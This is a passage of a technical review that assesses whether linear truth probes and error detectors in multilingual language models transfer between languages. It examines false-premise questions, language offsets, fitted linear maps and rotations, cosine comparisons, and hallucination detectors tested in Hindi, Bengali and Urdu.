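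In a smaller run with only English, Thai and Chinese, average accuracy in a new language rose sharply from 53.1% at layer 4, barely above chance, to 66.3% at layer 5. It was 86.0% by layer 18. A mean shift recovers much of the lost accuracy in the low layers, so the language offset accounts for part of the failure there.

Xiao and colleagues take the pattern as support for an earlier hypothesis that multilingual models process a question in three phases, with the early layers working in the language of the input, the middle layers in English or another dominant language, and the last layers in the input language again. The rise and fall in transfer fits this hypothesis, but it would fit equally well if the middle layers used a representation that wasn't specific to any language.

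How well a probe transfers to a new language also depends on which tokens' activations it uses. Xiao and colleagues compared probes on the last token with probes on the average over all tokens. Within a language, the two were about equally accurate, at 86.8% and 86.1%. In a new language, the last-token probes scored 84.0% and the averaged ones 79.5%. This is probably because the average includes many activations that mostly reflect individual words, and these activations differ more between languages than the model's summary of the whole question does.

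#### The drop from English to Khmer

Even at the best layer of Qwen2.5-7B, the English probe scored 89% on English questions but only 79% on Khmer ones. With 240 test questions, a score of 79% has a standard error of about 2.6 points, so the drop is too large to be noise. Probes trained in every other language also scored lowest on Khmer.

In contrast, probes trained on Khmer scored about as well on other languages as on Khmer. Xiao and colleagues infer an asymmetry between high-resource and low-resource languages. They think the features that identify false premises in Khmer also exist in the English activations, but some of the features used for English are missing in Khmer.

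A simpler explanation is that Khmer questions are hard for any probe. Suppose every probe, whatever its training language, scored 89% on English questions and 79% on Khmer ones. The truth direction would then be perfectly shared, yet the English probe would lose 10 points when tested on Khmer, and the Khmer probe would gain 10 when tested on English. Comparing each probe with its own score in its training language would therefore make Khmer look like an excellent language to train on and English a poor one.

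Most of what Xiao and colleagues report fits this explanation. If it is correct, probes trained on other languages should transfer worst to Khmer, and a Khmer probe's score should drop little on other languages because it is already low on Khmer. When Qwen2.5 has to answer false-premise questions, it handles far fewer correctly in Khmer than in English, so it probably understands the Khmer versions less well. After a linear map aligns the languages, Khmer probes also do better on the other languages than on Khmer.

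Comparing an English probe with a Khmer probe on the same Khmer questions shows how much accuracy is lost in transfer. If the Khmer probe also scores about 79%, nothing was lost, but if it scores 87%, the loss is about 8 points. The averages over all languages are more useful than the single drop from English to Khmer. Every language appears equally often as the source and as the target, so differences in difficulty cancel out. On average, a probe trained in the target language scores 86.8%, and a probe from another language scores 84.0%, which is 2.8 points lower. If English and Khmer are a typical pair, most of the 10-point drop comes from the difficulty of Khmer.

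They may not be typical, and difficulty can't explain everything. Xiao and colleagues describe transfer from Thai to Chinese and Indonesian at the 19th layer as only modest. If the direction were perfectly shared, a Thai probe would do as well on Chinese as a Chinese probe does.

Research on grammar shows how easily weak probes can be confused with weak transfer. Rahbar tested probes for verb agreement in the model XGLM-1.7B on all 272 ordered pairs of 17 languages. Transfer fell as the grammatical distance between the two languages grew (correlation −0.66), as one would expect if similar languages shared more of their representations. However, a probe's performance in its own language also fell as that language's distance from the rest of the sample grew (correlation −0.74). Four probes were at or below chance in their own language, and Rahbar argues that a transfer score is meaningless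 when the probe has no signal to transfer.

Low-resource languages don't always make better training data. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026) found that grammaticality probes in Llama 3.2 1B transferred better from English than from other languages. A probe trained on Swedish had AUROCs of only 0.52 to 0.59 in Dutch, Italian, Russian, Japanese and Chinese. The paper attributes this to English dominating the model's representations. This makes Xiao and colleagues' reading of the Khmer results less convincing as a general account, but doesn't refute it, because the model is small and the probes detect grammaticality rather than truth.

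### Other features that could carry over

If a probe transfers well, it must be detecting something that exists in both languages. That could be truth, but it could also be shared spelling, wording that translation preserves, or how familiar a fact is.

#### Names with the same spelling

Shared spelling is a serious concern for German, Vietnamese, Indonesian and Malay, which use the Latin alphabet, as English does. It is less of a concern for the run with English, Thai and Chinese, which use three different scripts, and transfer there still averaged 86.0%. Some brand names probably stay in Latin letters in Thai and Chinese text, but they seem unlikely to explain a score that high.

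The results by layer also suggest that shared spelling does not directly explain the transfer. Shared spelling should help most near the input, where activations still largely reflect the tokens themselves, but transfer was worst there. Shared names may still help indirectly by making it easier for the model to recognise whom or what a question is about. The model would then understand the question better in the new language, which would help the probe.

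#### Wording that survives translation

Multilingual truth datasets are mostly translations from English, so any habit of the people who wrote the false items will appear in every language. This risk is small for simple templates but larger for Xiao and colleagues' questions, because annotators had to invent false premises by hand. According to the annotation instructions, "How many humans have landed on Mars?" has no false premise, since the answer can be zero. An annotator could add one by asking how many people had landed there "as part of the first manned mission in 2020". Another example is a question about the age of Leonardo DiCaprio's second child.

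If annotators often did this, false-premise questions would tend to be longer and contain more ordinals, dates and specific details. A probe could then learn to detect unusually specific questions instead of falsehood, and it would still work in Thai or Khmer because a good translation keeps the ordinal and the date. The flipped counterparts offer some protection because they keep the topic the same, but they don't protect against wording that regularly differs between the two versions.

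Ahmad and colleagues use a safer design. Their true and false claims come from 18 fixed templates, such as "The official language of S is O", and differ only in the object O, so a probe can't use extra words to tell them apart. They take the false object from a list of candidates for that template and put it in the same position in every language.

Their prompts contain another possible cue, because the model has to answer with the English word TRUE or FALSE in every language. Just before the answer, its activation may already encode the word it is about to produce, so an English probe at that position could transfer to other languages by detecting that word. Probes on a bare statement or question, as in Xiao and colleagues' experiment, avoid this problem.

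#### Grammatical and natural sentences

Models represent grammaticality, as well as truth, in a similar way across languages. *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026) first checked that grammatical and ungrammatical sentences could be told apart within German, French, Russian, Hebrew and Chinese. It then trained probes only on English sentences, and these probes generalised to the other five languages. If false statements sound slightly less natural than true ones after translation, an English probe that detects naturalness would look like a truth probe when tested on the translations.

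Agreement errors are a plausible example. A template with a slot for a country may need a different preposition or case ending for each name. If the translator handles common countries correctly and rare ones badly, and rare countries appear more often in the false statements, grammatical correctness will correlate with truth. Marks and Tegmark reduce this risk by choosing false countries with matched frequencies.

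#### Familiar facts

The alternative explanation that is hardest to rule out is that the probe detects familiar associations, such as the one between Lyon and France, rather than truth. These associations exist in many languages, so such a probe would transfer between them and classify nearly every affirmative statement correctly. It would also detect the odd pairing in a false statement such as "Google released ChatGPT".

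Negated statements can separate familiarity from truth. In Llama 2 70B, the correlation between the truth of a statement and its log-probability is −0.63 on Marks and Tegmark's negated city statements and −0.89 on their negated Spanish–English translations. True negated statements are thus usually less likely than false ones, so a probe for familiarity should score well below chance on them, as the early-layer probes of Poulis and colleagues did. Xiao and colleagues' matrix has no equivalent test, because flipping a question's premise replaces an unfamiliar combination with a familiar one, or the reverse.

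How familiar a fact is also affects how well any probe can do in the new language. Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, used a machine translation model to translate true and false English statements into French and Spanish, then trained new probes on the translations. For Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, probes had reached AUROCs of at least 0.96 on the original statements. Typos and strange word order lowered the scores roughly in line with how improbable the altered text was under the model. Translation lowered them more, although the translated text was not measurably less probable under the model.

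These probes were trained on the translated statements, so transfer did not cause the loss. The signal would also have been weaker for an English probe tested on the same French statements, and comparing its French and English scores would have wrongly attributed the whole loss to the change of language. The result differs from the near-perfect French and Spanish scores that Li and colleagues found. They used a single template about cities, while Haller and colleagues used statements on six topics and a different translator. Either difference could explain the gap.

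A model may also have learned the same fact separately in each language. *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* (2026) continued training an English model on Persian, which shares no script and almost no vocabulary with English. In the strictest test, the Persian text never mentioned the subjects of the facts, and the wrong answers were chosen so that loose associations would not help. Very little factual knowledge carried over from English to Persian.

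A shared truth direction is still possible. A model could learn from French text that Lyon is in France, learn it again from Persian text, and mark both statements as true in the same way. But a probe's success on famous cities may not extend to facts that appear in the training data only in English. Transfer experiments could test this by comparing well-known facts with facts documented mainly in one language.

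### A baseline that uses only the wording

*How High Is 0.6?* checks for telltale wording by training classifiers on counts of short sequences of words and characters, without using the language model. Each classifier has the same training and test statements as the probe, so its accuracy shows how much of the probe's score could come from wording alone.

The table compares this baseline with the accuracies that Marks and Tegmark published for probes on two Llama 2 models. Chance is 0.50.

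| Training statements | Test statements | Wording only | Probe, 13B | Probe, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number comparisons, "larger" and "smaller" | Spanish–English translations | 0.49 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Cities, plain and negated | Negated translations | 0.50 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| Cities, plain | Cities, negated | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.37 |
| "Larger than" | "Smaller than" | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.55 |

In the first two rows, wording can't explain the probes' success, because the baseline is at chance and the probes are almost perfect. *How High Is 0.6?* divides a probe's improvement over the baseline by the largest improvement possible. For the first row, this gives (0.97 − 0.49)/(1 − 0.49), or 0.94.

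The probes do worse in the last two rows. On negated cities, the 70B probe scores 0.37, almost the same as a classifier that has only memorised which city goes with which country. When the 13B probe is trained on "larger than" and tested on "smaller than", it gets nearly every statement wrong, as does the baseline. Both tests reverse the relation between wording and truth, and a multilingual experiment should include similar tests.

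*How High Is 0.6?* applies the baseline only to English truth datasets, and Xiao and colleagues report none for their multilingual questions. Testing a classifier trained on English character sequences on German would be informative, because it could still use shared names. On Khmer, it would almost inevitably score close to chance, because hardly any sequences occur in both scripts. That result would be falsely reassuring, because a multilingual model can recognize Khmer ordinals that the classifier can't, so a probe for overly specific questions would still transfer.

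A better version would train and test the wording classifier within each language. If it scored 70% on the English premise questions, some of the probe's 89% could come from wording, and the same cue could help the probe in every other language. Translating the Khmer test questions back into English and running the English classifier on them would directly test whether the cue survived translation.

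Most of the materials for a more decisive transfer test already exist. Xiao and colleagues' translated statements cover eight languages, including Thai, which has its own script. If researchers added negated versions, they could train a truth probe in each language and test it in all the others. A probe that detected familiarity rather than truth would clearly fail this test. To see whether machine translation matters, researchers could also test an English probe on Calvo Figueras and colleagues' professional translations of TruthfulQA. Their four languages include Basque, which is unrelated to English but uses the Latin alphabet.

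## How the truth directions of different languages line up

An English probe can fail on German either because the German activations are all displaced from the English ones or because the German truth direction differs from the English one. These failures affect accuracy and AUROC differently, so comparing the two metrics gives a first indication of which has occurred.

### Offsets and rotations

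Suppose each German activation equals its English counterpart h plus a constant vector δ, the language offset. Before the function σ turns it into a probability, the English probe's score for the German item is

w·(h + δ) + b = (w·h + b) + w·δ.

An offset δ shifts every score by the same amount, w·δ. This preserves the order of the items, so AUROC doesn't change. Accuracy can still drop sharply because the threshold doesn't move with the scores. An offset perpendicular to w has no effect on the scores, whatever its length.

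An example with four items in two dimensions shows the difference. In English, the true items lie at (2, 1) and (2, −1) and the false ones at (−2, 1) and (−2, −1). The probe uses an item's first coordinate as its score and labels the item true if the score is above zero.

| German items | True | False | Accuracy | AUROC | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as English | (2, ±1) | (−2, ±1) | 100% | 1 | None needed |
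| Shifted by (5, 0) | (7, ±1) | (3, ±1) | 50% | 1 | Mean shift |
| Turned by 90 degrees | (±1, 2) | (±1, −2) | 50% | 0.5 | Rotation |

After the shift, the true items score 7 and the false ones 3, so the probe labels all four true. Subtracting (5, 0) from each item undoes the shift. After the quarter turn, one true and one false item score 1, and the other two score −1. The turned items are still centred on (0, 0), so subtracting their mean changes nothing, and only turning them back helps.

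Smaller rotations harm the probe's performance less. In this example, the probe makes no mistakes until the angle passes about 63 degrees. Beyond 90 degrees, it starts to rank false statements above true ones, and at 180 degrees its AUROC is 0, similar to that of the early-layer probes on negated statements.

Adding a constant vector to every German activation has the same effect on a linear probe as changing its bias b, so a mean shift only moves the threshold. Ahmad and colleagues make the same point about any linear read-out, but note that a shift applied inside a running model can also change the ranking of statements, because the later layers aren't linear.

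### The angle between two probes

Li and colleagues compared the directions themselves. At each layer, they computed the cosine similarity between the weight vectors of two languages' probes,

cos(w_A, w_B) = w_A·w_B / (|w_A| |w_B|),

which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. In Qwen 1.8B, the German and French probes had cosines above 0.6 with the English probe at most layers, which means angles of less than 53 degrees. For Tamil, Telugu and Oriya, the cosines typically stayed below 0.3, or more than 72 degrees.

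These figures come from sentiment probes trained on the hotel opinions. Li and colleagues report the same pattern for the city statements and for their other four models. Similarity to English often peaked in the middle layers for high-resource languages and stayed low throughout for other languages. Li and colleagues suggest that the models may not be learning deeper linguistic concepts effectively in all languages.

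The evidence doesn't support that conclusion for truth. In these three languages, the same model's final-layer probes for the city statements had below-chance accuracy, so their cosines with the English probe will probably be low whatever the model represents.

Noise lowers the cosine between two probes' weight vectors, even when both probes are good. Suppose each weight vector is the same direction t plus an error, and the errors are perpendicular to t and to each other. If each error has three times the squared length of t, the cosine is 1/(1 + 3), or 0.25, even though both vectors share the direction t. Training two English probes on separate halves of the English data would give a rough estimate of the highest cosine to expect between languages. If those two probes had a cosine of only 0.7, a cosine of 0.6 between English and German would be about as high as one could expect.

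Parallel data can also raise the cosine. When a logistic probe is trained with a penalty on the length of its weight vector, that vector is a weighted sum of the training activations. With about 800 opinions in 2,048 dimensions, the probe can fit even random labels. If both training sets contain the same opinions, and the model represents each German opinion much like its English translation, the two sums may be similar whatever the labels mean. A good control would be to give each opinion a random label, use that label in every language, and measure how much of the 0.6 cosine remains.

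According to Ahmad and colleagues, the cosine between two random directions in d dimensions has a standard deviation of about 1/√d. For Qwen 1.8B this is 0.02, so even a cosine of 0.2 between two languages' truth directions would suggest some overlap.

Other studies have found much higher cosines for other concepts. *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?* (2025) reports cosines of about 0.8 between the topic vectors of different languages in four larger models, including Llama 3.1 70B. *Steering with Multilingual Lexicons for Sentiment Control in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) compares each language's sentiment direction with a multilingual one and reports cosines from 0.982 to 0.997 in Gemma 3. Even for Javanese, a low-resource language, the cosine was 0.937 in Qwen 3 and 0.970 in Llama 3.2.

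Comparing each language's direction with a multilingual direction somewhat overstates how similar the languages' directions are if the multilingual direction is an average. For example, four directions with pairwise cosines of 0.6 would each have a cosine of 0.84 with their mean. But values above 0.98 would still mean that the languages' directions are nearly parallel. The low values for Tamil and Oriya are therefore not typical of every model, language and method, although none of these newer figures is for truth directions.

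### Giving more weight to directions that vary

The plain cosine treats all dimensions alike, including those in which activations hardly vary. Two probes can differ a lot in such dimensions and still give every statement almost the same score. Ying and colleagues therefore weight the comparison by Σ, the covariance matrix of the test activations:

cos_Σ(w_A, w_B) = w_Aᵀ Σ w_B / (√(w_Aᵀ Σ w_A) √(w_Bᵀ Σ w_B)).

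The weighted cosine between two probes' weight vectors is the correlation between their scores on the test items. Suppose activations have a variance of 4 along the first of three coordinates and 0.01 along each of the other two. The weight vectors (1, 3, 0) and (1, 0, 3) have a plain cosine of 0.1. Their weighted cosine is 4/4.09, or 0.98, because both scores depend almost entirely on the first coordinate.

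Ying and colleagues trained probes on several kinds of truth and lying in Llama 3.3 70B and tested each probe on the other kinds. The weighted cosine between probes explained 98% of the variance in transfer AUROC, compared with 56% for the plain cosine. Most plain cosines were near zero, even for a probe trained on definitions that reached an AUROC of 0.99 on empirical facts. Fewer than 200 directions in the model's 8,192-dimensional space carried most of the variation in the data. In simulations with five different data distributions, the weighted cosine explained at least 95.7% of the variance, while the plain cosine explained between 1% and 55%.

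Ying and colleagues leave the theory behind this near-perfect fit to future work, but part of the explanation seems straightforward. The probe trained on the target data is nearly perfect there, so any probe whose scores correlate strongly with its scores must also separate true from false. The weighted cosine therefore largely restates the transfer result and isn't independent evidence for a shared direction. It is mainly useful here for showing that a low plain cosine doesn't necessarily mean a different truth signal. The tests covered kinds of truth rather than languages, but the reasoning applies to any two probes. The weighted cosine can't fix the Tamil comparison, though, because that would require a Tamil probe that works.

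Ahmad and colleagues corrected a similar mistake in an earlier version of their paper, which had attributed the model's poor verdicts outside English to a truth direction almost perpendicular to the direction that determines its answer. When they measured this angle on 570 claims, it was close to 90 degrees in every language, including English, where the verdicts are better, so the angle doesn't explain the difference. How well the model separates true from false items depends on the gap between the two groups along the direction that determines its answer, divided by the spread of scores within each group. If the gap is large enough relative to the spread, even a cosine of 0.05 between the two directions can give excellent separation.

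### Eight languages in one plot

Xiao and colleagues looked for a common geometry in their translated true and false statements, using activations from layer 19 of Qwen2.5-7B. The eight languages were English, Spanish, German, Italian, Portuguese, French, Indonesian and Thai. For two labelled groups, linear discriminant analysis finds the direction

v = S⁻¹(μ_true − μ_false),

where μ_true and μ_false are the group means and S is the covariance within the groups.

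Xiao and colleagues fitted the method three times, first to language labels, then to combinations of topic and truth, and finally to truth alone. They used one axis from each fit to make a three-dimensional plot. The languages formed parallel clouds, and a nearly horizontal plane separated true from false statements across all topics. A similar plot for questions in five languages about real and invented entities also showed a clear division. They conclude that the model represents this information in a language-neutral way.

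Because the fitting used truth labels from all eight languages, true and false statements could separate in the plot even without a common direction. If each language had its own truth direction, perpendicular to the other seven, the sum of the eight directions would still separate true from false in every language. If true and false statements in each language were four standard deviations apart along that language's own direction, they would be 4/√8, or 1.4, standard deviations apart along the sum. That gives an AUROC of 0.84, at which the two groups would visibly overlap but still appear to share a common direction. A very clean separation would therefore be some evidence of a common direction, but a plot is a poor way to judge how clean the separation is.

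The parallel arrangement also comes partly from how the plot is drawn. The three axes were fitted separately and may not be perpendicular in the model's activation space, but the plot shows them at right angles. Overfitting is a smaller concern because there are nearly 49,000 statements and only 3,584 dimensions.

### How much a mean shift recovers

Xiao and colleagues' corrections are more informative, although they tested them on the questions with true and false premises and not on the statements. For an English probe and Khmer questions, the mean shift replaces each Khmer activation h with

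h + (μ_E − μ_K),

where μ_E and μ_K are the mean activations of the English and Khmer training questions. The table gives average accuracy in a new language for the smaller run with English, Thai and Chinese.

| Correction | Layer 4 | Layer 5 | Layer 17 | Layer 18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.1% | 66.3% | 85.3% | 86.0% |
| Mean shift, parallel questions | 75.6% | 78.9% | 86.5% | 86.5% |
| Mean shift, unrelated questions | 72.0% | 77.9% | 86.0% | 86.6% |

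In the last row, each language's mean comes from about 7,000 questions that were not translations of one another. This worked almost as well, so the offset depends mostly on the language, not on the particular questions.

A mean shift only moves a linear probe's threshold, so at layer 4 the directions of the uncorrected probes were already good enough for 76% accuracy. Most of the apparent failure to transfer came from a badly placed threshold. Xiao and colleagues describe the low layers as working in separate language subspaces before the languages converge. The offset between languages is clearly large at that depth, but the directions that mark false premises must already overlap. Measuring AUROC would have shown this overlap without any correction.

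*How Language Directions Align with Token Geometry in Multilingual LLMs* reports that a classifier can identify the language at every layer after the embedding layer. This is compatible with a common truth direction, because languages can share that direction while their representations remain offset from each other at every one of these layers.

By layer 18, the shift adds only half a percentage point. Xiao and colleagues attribute the remaining gap between transferred probes and a language's own probes to differences in orientation and in how much each dimension is stretched.

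### The linear map and the labels it carries over

To correct for orientation and stretching, Xiao and colleagues fitted an unrestricted linear map. Let each row of X_E be the activation of an English training question, and the same row of X_K the activation of its Khmer translation. The map is the matrix W that minimises

‖X_E − X_K W‖²,

the sum of squared differences between the English activations and the mapped Khmer ones. The solution they use is W = X_K⁺ X_E, where X_K⁺ is the pseudo-inverse of X_K, a substitute for the inverse that exists for any matrix. Averaged over the eight languages in Qwen2.5-7B, the mean shift closed much of the gap to a language's own probes, and the linear map closed nearly all of it. Since this held on questions that were absent from the fitting, Xiao and colleagues conclude that the map captures the geometric relationship between the languages and doesn't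 merely overfit.

A little algebra shows why the map's success is less telling than it seems. The English probe's score for a mapped Khmer activation h, leaving out b, is

(hW)w = h(Ww), with Ww = X_K⁺(X_E w).

The vector X_E w contains the English probe's scores on the English training questions. Multiplying it by X_K⁺ gives the least-squares weights for predicting those scores from the Khmer activations. Combining the English probe with this map therefore gives a Khmer probe trained on the English probe's scores instead of the labels.

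Those scores are almost as good as labels, because the English probe was trained on the same questions. With about 960 questions in 3,584 dimensions, it can very likely sort them perfectly. Fitting the map therefore applies the labels to the Khmer questions indirectly, through the scores and the translation pairs. The procedure should come close to a normal Khmer probe's accuracy whenever a probe can detect false premises in Khmer, even if the Khmer direction is unrelated to the English one. Scrambling the pairs wouldn't reveal this problem, because it would also scramble the scores.

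A more informative test would fit the map on ordinary translated sentences that the probe has never seen and that contain no deliberate falsehoods. The map would then have to place false premises correctly based only on how the model represents other sentences in the two languages. Xiao and colleagues suggest computing the maps from larger parallel corpora, but as a way to scale up the method.

Fitting a rotation is a stricter test because a rotation can't change distances. The best rotation has a closed form. If A and B hold the centred activations of the two languages, and AᵀB has the singular value decomposition UΣVᵀ, then the best rotation is R = UVᵀ. Here Σ is the diagonal matrix of singular values, not a covariance.

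Even this rotation isn't unique when there are fewer pairs than dimensions. Ahmad and colleagues calculate that 750 pairs in 4,096 dimensions leave a family of equally good solutions with about 5.6 million free parameters. These solutions differ only in how they map directions outside the span of the fitting data. In the two models they checked, those directions accounted for at most 1.7% of a new activation's squared length, and choosing a different solution changed AUROC by less than 0.001.

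The least-squares map sets everything in those unreached directions to zero. Ahmad and colleagues illustrate this with two claims in three dimensions that have no component along the third axis. The map sends both claims exactly to their English partners but deletes any third-axis component of a new claim, while the rotation can leave that component unchanged. In practice, the deleted share is small, so the map's stretching and shrinking of the remaining directions probably does more damage. Applying the least-squares map inside a running model made the model's verdicts worse, whereas applying the rotation improved them.

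### Why Khmer probes did better on other languages

Xiao and colleagues' most surprising result also depends on the unrestricted map. Khmer probes did better on questions mapped into Khmer's space from the other languages than on Khmer questions. Xiao and colleagues call this weak-to-strong generalisation and suggest that Khmer's space filters out details specific to the original language, such as its syntax, and keeps the core meaning.

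The supporting evidence includes two measures of how widely activations spread before and after mapping. Effective dimensionality is the number of principal components needed to capture 95% of the variance. The participation ratio is (Σσ_i²)² / Σσ_i⁴, where σ_i are the singular values of the centred activations. If the variance is equal in k directions and zero elsewhere, the ratio is k.

| Mapping | Effective dimensionality | Participation ratio |
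|---|---|---|
| English into Khmer's space | 116 → 87 | 26.3 → 19.3 |
| Khmer into English's space | 103 → 97 | 15.9 → 18.1 |

Xiao and colleagues interpret the drop from 116 to 87 as the removal of noise, and the rise in participation ratio from 15.9 to 18.1 as a loss of focus when Khmer enters the English space. But effective dimensionality falls in both directions, as expected from a least-squares prediction, which tends to lose whatever it can't predict. The two participation ratios after mapping are also close, at 19.3 and 18.1. One fell and the other rose mainly because English started much higher than Khmer. The figures cover only one pair of languages, and no evidence links the lost dimensions to the gain in accuracy.

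A simpler explanation follows from the algebra of the map. Applying a Khmer probe to mapped English questions is equivalent to using an English probe trained on the Khmer probe's scores. Those scores nearly match the labels on the training questions, so the result should perform like an ordinary English probe. If Khmer questions are harder for every probe, the Khmer probe would then do better on English than on Khmer even without any filtering.

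A rotation could help decide between the explanations. It leaves both measures of spread unchanged, so if Khmer probes kept their advantage after a rotation, noise removal could not be the reason.

Xiao and colleagues also report that in Qwen2.5-14B, some languages did best with a probe trained on another language. Khmer reached 88.2% with a Malay probe from layer 29, and Thai reached 88.3% with a Chinese probe from layer 30, both after linear mapping. These are the best of several hundred combinations of layer and language, and each score has a standard error of about two points. Unless the combinations were chosen using separate data, these scores are probably a little too high. The finding is still useful for building a detector, where it doesn't matter why a combination works.

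### What a fitted map can prove

Even a map fitted on unrelated sentences would only show that the truth directions of two languages can be aligned, not that the model represents truth in the same place for both. A map could also align the truth directions of two separately trained models, which have no representation space in common.

In *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training*, Zhou, Salhan and colleagues (2026) studied small transformers that were each trained on a single language. The models shared no weights, vocabulary or training text, and at most 0.1% of the non-English models' training text was in English. For each of 36 language pairs, the researchers used about 4,000 translated sentences to fit a rotation between the two models' activations. They then took new sentences in one language and searched the candidate translations for the one with the nearest activation. This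 was the correct translation 0.2% of the time without a map and 88.7% of the time with the rotation. An unrestricted linear map with a constant added reached 81.4%, and a small neural network reached 80.9%.

The rotations also preserved information that the receiving model could use. Zhou and colleagues took the English model's activation at the name of a country, rotated it, and inserted it into another model as that model processed a sentence about a different country's capital. The capital of the inserted country became more probable in 66% to 85% of cases, depending on the language. Random activations had this effect in about 50% of cases, and activations from the receiving model itself in 76% to 98%. The figures are somewhat optimistic because they use the starting layer that worked best for each language. But the rotation was computed from whole sentences on other subjects, so this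 test was much harder than mapping the same questions a probe was trained on.

These experiments concern translations and capitals, and Zhou and colleagues did not test truth probes. But if a rotation can map facts between networks that have never shared a coordinate system, finding one that works between English and German in a single network can't establish that the two languages share a coordinate system there.

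*A theory of platonic representations in language models* (Doshi, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) shows that a single network can keep matching but separate representations of two languages. It uses artificial languages that share abstract grammar rules, which stand in for meaning, but have different surface rules and symbols. After one transformer learned two such languages, its middle layers represented translated sentences with similar neighbourhoods, meaning that sentences close together in one language had translations close together in the other. Yet a probe trained to detect an abstract feature in the first language largely failed on the second. More training data made the neighbourhoods more alike but didn't make the probe transfer.

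The probe transferred between languages once the model's training data contained enough mixed-language sentences. To create these, Doshi and colleagues swapped each language-specific part of a sentence for its equivalent in the other language with probability ε. The number of training sentences needed for transfer grew in proportion to 1/ε, so transfer depended roughly on the total amount of mixed text. This makes sense because without mixed sentences, nothing in the training data rewards the model for using the same coordinates in both languages.

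A probe that works in another language unchanged is better evidence of a common location than any probe that has been corrected for that language. *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry* (2026) runs the relevant tests separately, on tasks whose answers are numbers. One test checks whether an input in one language gives the highest score to the right number word in another. Another measures the cosine between different languages' average activations for the same answer, after centring each language's activations.

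For truth and false premises, the most direct evidence of alignment is still how well uncorrected probes transfer. Xiao and colleagues' probes lost only about three points on average in a new language, so the directions must overlap substantially even without a map between them. Doshi and colleagues' theory predicts the least overlap for languages that seldom appear in mixed text. Khmer may well be one of these, but its lower scores can't confirm the prediction because they may only reflect harder questions.

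## Detecting the model's own errors across languages

Papers usually refer to probes for answer correctness as "hallucination detectors" and count any wrong answer as a hallucination. Results on transfer between languages seem to conflict. In one study, detectors trained on English were barely better than chance in Urdu. In another, detectors trained on English did better on a mixture of Hindi and English than on English alone.

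### How detectors and answers decline

Datta and colleagues tested two Mistral and two Llama models, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, on questions in English, German, Hindi, Bengali and Urdu. Three tasks each test recall of a single fact about a place: its capital, country or official language. Each of these tasks has about 2,500 questions per language, which GPT-4o-mini translated from English. Two other tasks use multiple-choice exam questions in science and the humanities, in every language except Urdu.

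The main detector is a neural network with one hidden layer of 256 units. Its input is the activations from the model's final layer at the first token of the answer. The table averages the results over the four models and over the tasks of each type.

| | English | German | Hindi | Bengali | Urdu |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Factual recall** | | | | | |
| Model's accuracy | 79% | 63% | 36% | 29% | 30% |
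| AUROC, detector trained on the same language | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| AUROC, detector trained on English | 0.82 | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.54 |
| AUROC, detector trained on all five | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| **Multiple choice** | | | | | |
| Model's accuracy | 64% | 55% | 44% | 42% | – |
| AUROC, detector trained on the same language | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.64 | – |
| AUROC, detector trained on English | 0.79 | 0.74 | 0.65 | 0.61 | – |
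| AUROC, detector trained on all four | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.65 | – |

On factual recall, switching from English to another language lowers the model's accuracy far more than it changes the AUROC of an error detector trained in that language. Datta and colleagues measure this as the drop in accuracy from English divided by the change in AUROC. For Mistral 24B on Bengali capitals, accuracy falls by 51 points and AUROC changes by one point, a ratio of 51. Such ratios are unstable because the denominator is so small. Over 20 random splits of the same data, the average change in AUROC was half a point, which would double the ratio.

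Chance-level AUROC is 0.5, while chance accuracy on free recall is near zero, so a fairer comparison measures each against its chance level. In Urdu, the models lose about 60% of their English accuracy on recall, while the detectors lose about an eighth of their lead over chance, so the finding holds for recall.

It doesn't hold for multiple choice, where guessing gives 25% accuracy. In Bengali, the models' and detectors' margins over chance both shrink by a little over half. Part of the reason is that a model's activations can't reveal whether a blind guess will be correct. Mistral 7B gets 23% to 26% of the Bengali exam questions right, about the same as guessing, and its detectors score 0.51 and 0.52.

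### English-trained detectors on factual recall

On factual recall, detectors trained only on English have an AUROC a fifth to a third lower in the other languages than in English. They achieve 41% of the lead over chance that a German-trained detector has in German, and only 15% of the lead that an Urdu-trained detector has in Urdu. On multiple choice, the corresponding figures are about 80% to 95%.

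The form of the answer probably explains much of this contrast. Final-layer activations largely reflect the next word, which differs between languages on factual recall but is a letter from A to D in every language on the exam questions. On factual recall, a detector trained on English may learn that answers starting with certain words are usually right, which helps little when the answers are in Urdu.

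A variant of the experiment supports this explanation. Datta and colleagues also averaged the activations over up to ten tokens of the answer, which should make the first word matter less. For the three smaller models, English-trained detectors then improved in 10 of the 12 combinations of recall task and language. On the question of which country a place is in, their AUROC rose from 0.55 to 0.71 in German and from 0.55 to 0.69 in Urdu. These gains are large for a small change in method, although transfer remained well below the same-language level and Datta and colleagues describe the overall pattern as unchanged.

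However, a detector can transfer well between languages on multiple choice without a shared truth signal. If a model tends to choose the same letter when it is unsure, the detector can learn to rate answers with that letter as less likely to be correct, which would work in any language. Computing AUROC separately for each answer letter would rule this out.

On the country task, detectors trained on German average 0.90 in German, the best score for any task and language, while those trained on English average 0.58 in German, lower than in Bengali. Label errors may contribute to this gap, though this is an inference. An answer counts as correct only if it contains the reference answer, so "USA" would be marked wrong if the reference were "Vereinigte Staaten". A detector trained on German could learn to treat answers starting with "USA" as wrong, but one trained on English could not. In a manual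 check of 50 German answers on this task, the rule's label differed from a human's on 10%, so label errors are unlikely to account for the whole gap.

Datta and colleagues offer a different explanation, that the signal reverses between languages, but the English detector's average AUROC of 0.54 in Urdu shows that its signal is mostly unrelated to correctness there. In their example, correct answers in English cluster around 5 on some axis and wrong ones around −5, while in Urdu correct answers cluster around −10 and wrong ones around 10. With such a reversal, an English detector would get nearly every Urdu answer wrong, and its AUROC would be close to 0.

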